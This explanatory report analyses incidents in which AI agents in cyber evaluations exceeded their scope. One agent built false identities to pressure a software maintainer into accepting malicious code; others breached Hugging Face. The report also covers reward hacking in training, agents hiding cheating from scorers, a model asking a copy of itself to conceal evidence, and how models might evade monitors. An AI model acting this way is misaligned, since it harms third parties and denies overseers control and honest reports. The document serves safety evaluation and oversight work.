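| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
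|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm from any of the 19 actions.

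AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber classifiers turned off, and it had not told the agents to avoid contacting or deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within its scope. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) wrote that the system prompt told agents to try other methods if their first approach failed. An agent with that instruction and a seemingly impossible task has no obvious point at which it may stop. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents used fewer shortcuts when they had an official way to report an obstacle.

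The mistaken prompt does not explain every case, because in some runs the agents had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended and still acted against outsiders. Those actions went beyond what the task required, although an agent with the right instructions may still be unable to carry them out. AISI believes the agents were trying to complete their task, and is not certain when they understood that they were dealing with real people.

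The other 112 runs make this incident more informative than an isolated report of an agent misbehaving. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. The table's rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore do not establish how often each model misbehaves in such runs. The clean record of the five other models is also not firm evidence of restraint, because even if they acted this way in 3% of runs, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no case in 44 runs.

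### Possible behaviour and its causes

A single confirmed incident refutes the claim that a model would never do something. Since July, evaluators can no longer safely assume that agents with a narrow technical task would give up rather than attack a company or invent people to deceive a stranger, at least when models of this strength run without their usual safeguards.

The cause is much harder to identify, because several conditions were present together. Both groups of agents were highly capable, had long or difficult tasks and lacked some safeguards. The agents in OpenAI's tests also influenced one another. Greater capability must have played some part, since a weaker agent could not have broken into Hugging Face even if it had tried. AISI acknowledges that it kept allowing internet access after its models became more capable than those for which it first accepted the risk. But we can't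 tell from either incident whether a weaker model would have been less likely to try.

OpenAI's records contain some evidence about optimisation pressure. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Training of this kind probably made the agents in July more likely to look for ways around obstacles. OpenAI did not compare them with a model that had the same training without the faulty rewards, so the size of the effect is unknown.

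By contrast, the agents stood to gain only a pass mark, which was no larger a reward than in any other test. An evaluator who expected extreme behaviour only when a model had much to gain would not have expected either incident.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI and AISI reduced the opportunities for such behaviour. OpenAI restricted its agents' access to networks and extended its monitoring of their written reasoning. It says the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI decided to justify internet access case by case, watch runs as they happen and check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route.

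OpenAI is also changing its training to discourage agents from exploiting graders or harming third parties. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's faulty reasoning in one of them. Its audits before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a security challenge that cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

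Better containment does not change a model's inclinations, so developers also need tests in which the model can still exceed its scope. OpenAI built one after July that gives a model a difficult or impossible ExploitGym task. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol left its scope in 48.2% of cases without production safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%.

This is a large improvement in a more capable model, and it is what we would expect if training had given the model a firmer limit. The comparison is fair only if Astra also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI found made such a large difference. OpenAI was also reporting on its own model, and it designed the test in response to a known failure, so a good result may not carry over to a different kind of obstacle.

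Outside tests from December 2026 also found low rates of reward hacking in OpenAI's newer models. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls their conclusions.

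The rates vary so widely that frontier models clearly differ in restraint. But a low rate may reflect a model's ability to solve the tasks without cheating more than its unwillingness to cheat, unless the scenarios include impossible tasks, as Anthropic's earlier tests did.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the claim that cheating on minor tasks suggests worse behavior when more is at stake. This is plausible for an agent that weighs only its reward, but less so for one that also weighs harm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that their agents took the harmful action less often when the consequences were graver. A cheating rate from one set of tasks cannot settle the question, which requires testing the same model on similar tasks with different stakes.

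### When a model stops showing faults

METR had warned in June that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR had some grounds for its concern about detection. OpenAI had told it that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR itself saw the model reason about the test it was in.

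Astra's rate of 0.0% is the kind of result METR had in mind. A model that has learned to stay within its scope would produce it, and so would a model that has learned to recognise the test. If both explanations predict the result equally well, it favours neither. The agents in July offer limited reassurance, because they tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer but wrote about it openly in their reasoning. OpenAI says it avoids training models on the content of that reasoning so that they have less reason to disguise it. While the reasoning remains candid, monitoring it can therefore reveal more than a score can.

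METR thinks that outsiders cannot rule out concealment through ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. So far they have usually had less access than that. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and could not check it against the company's records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.
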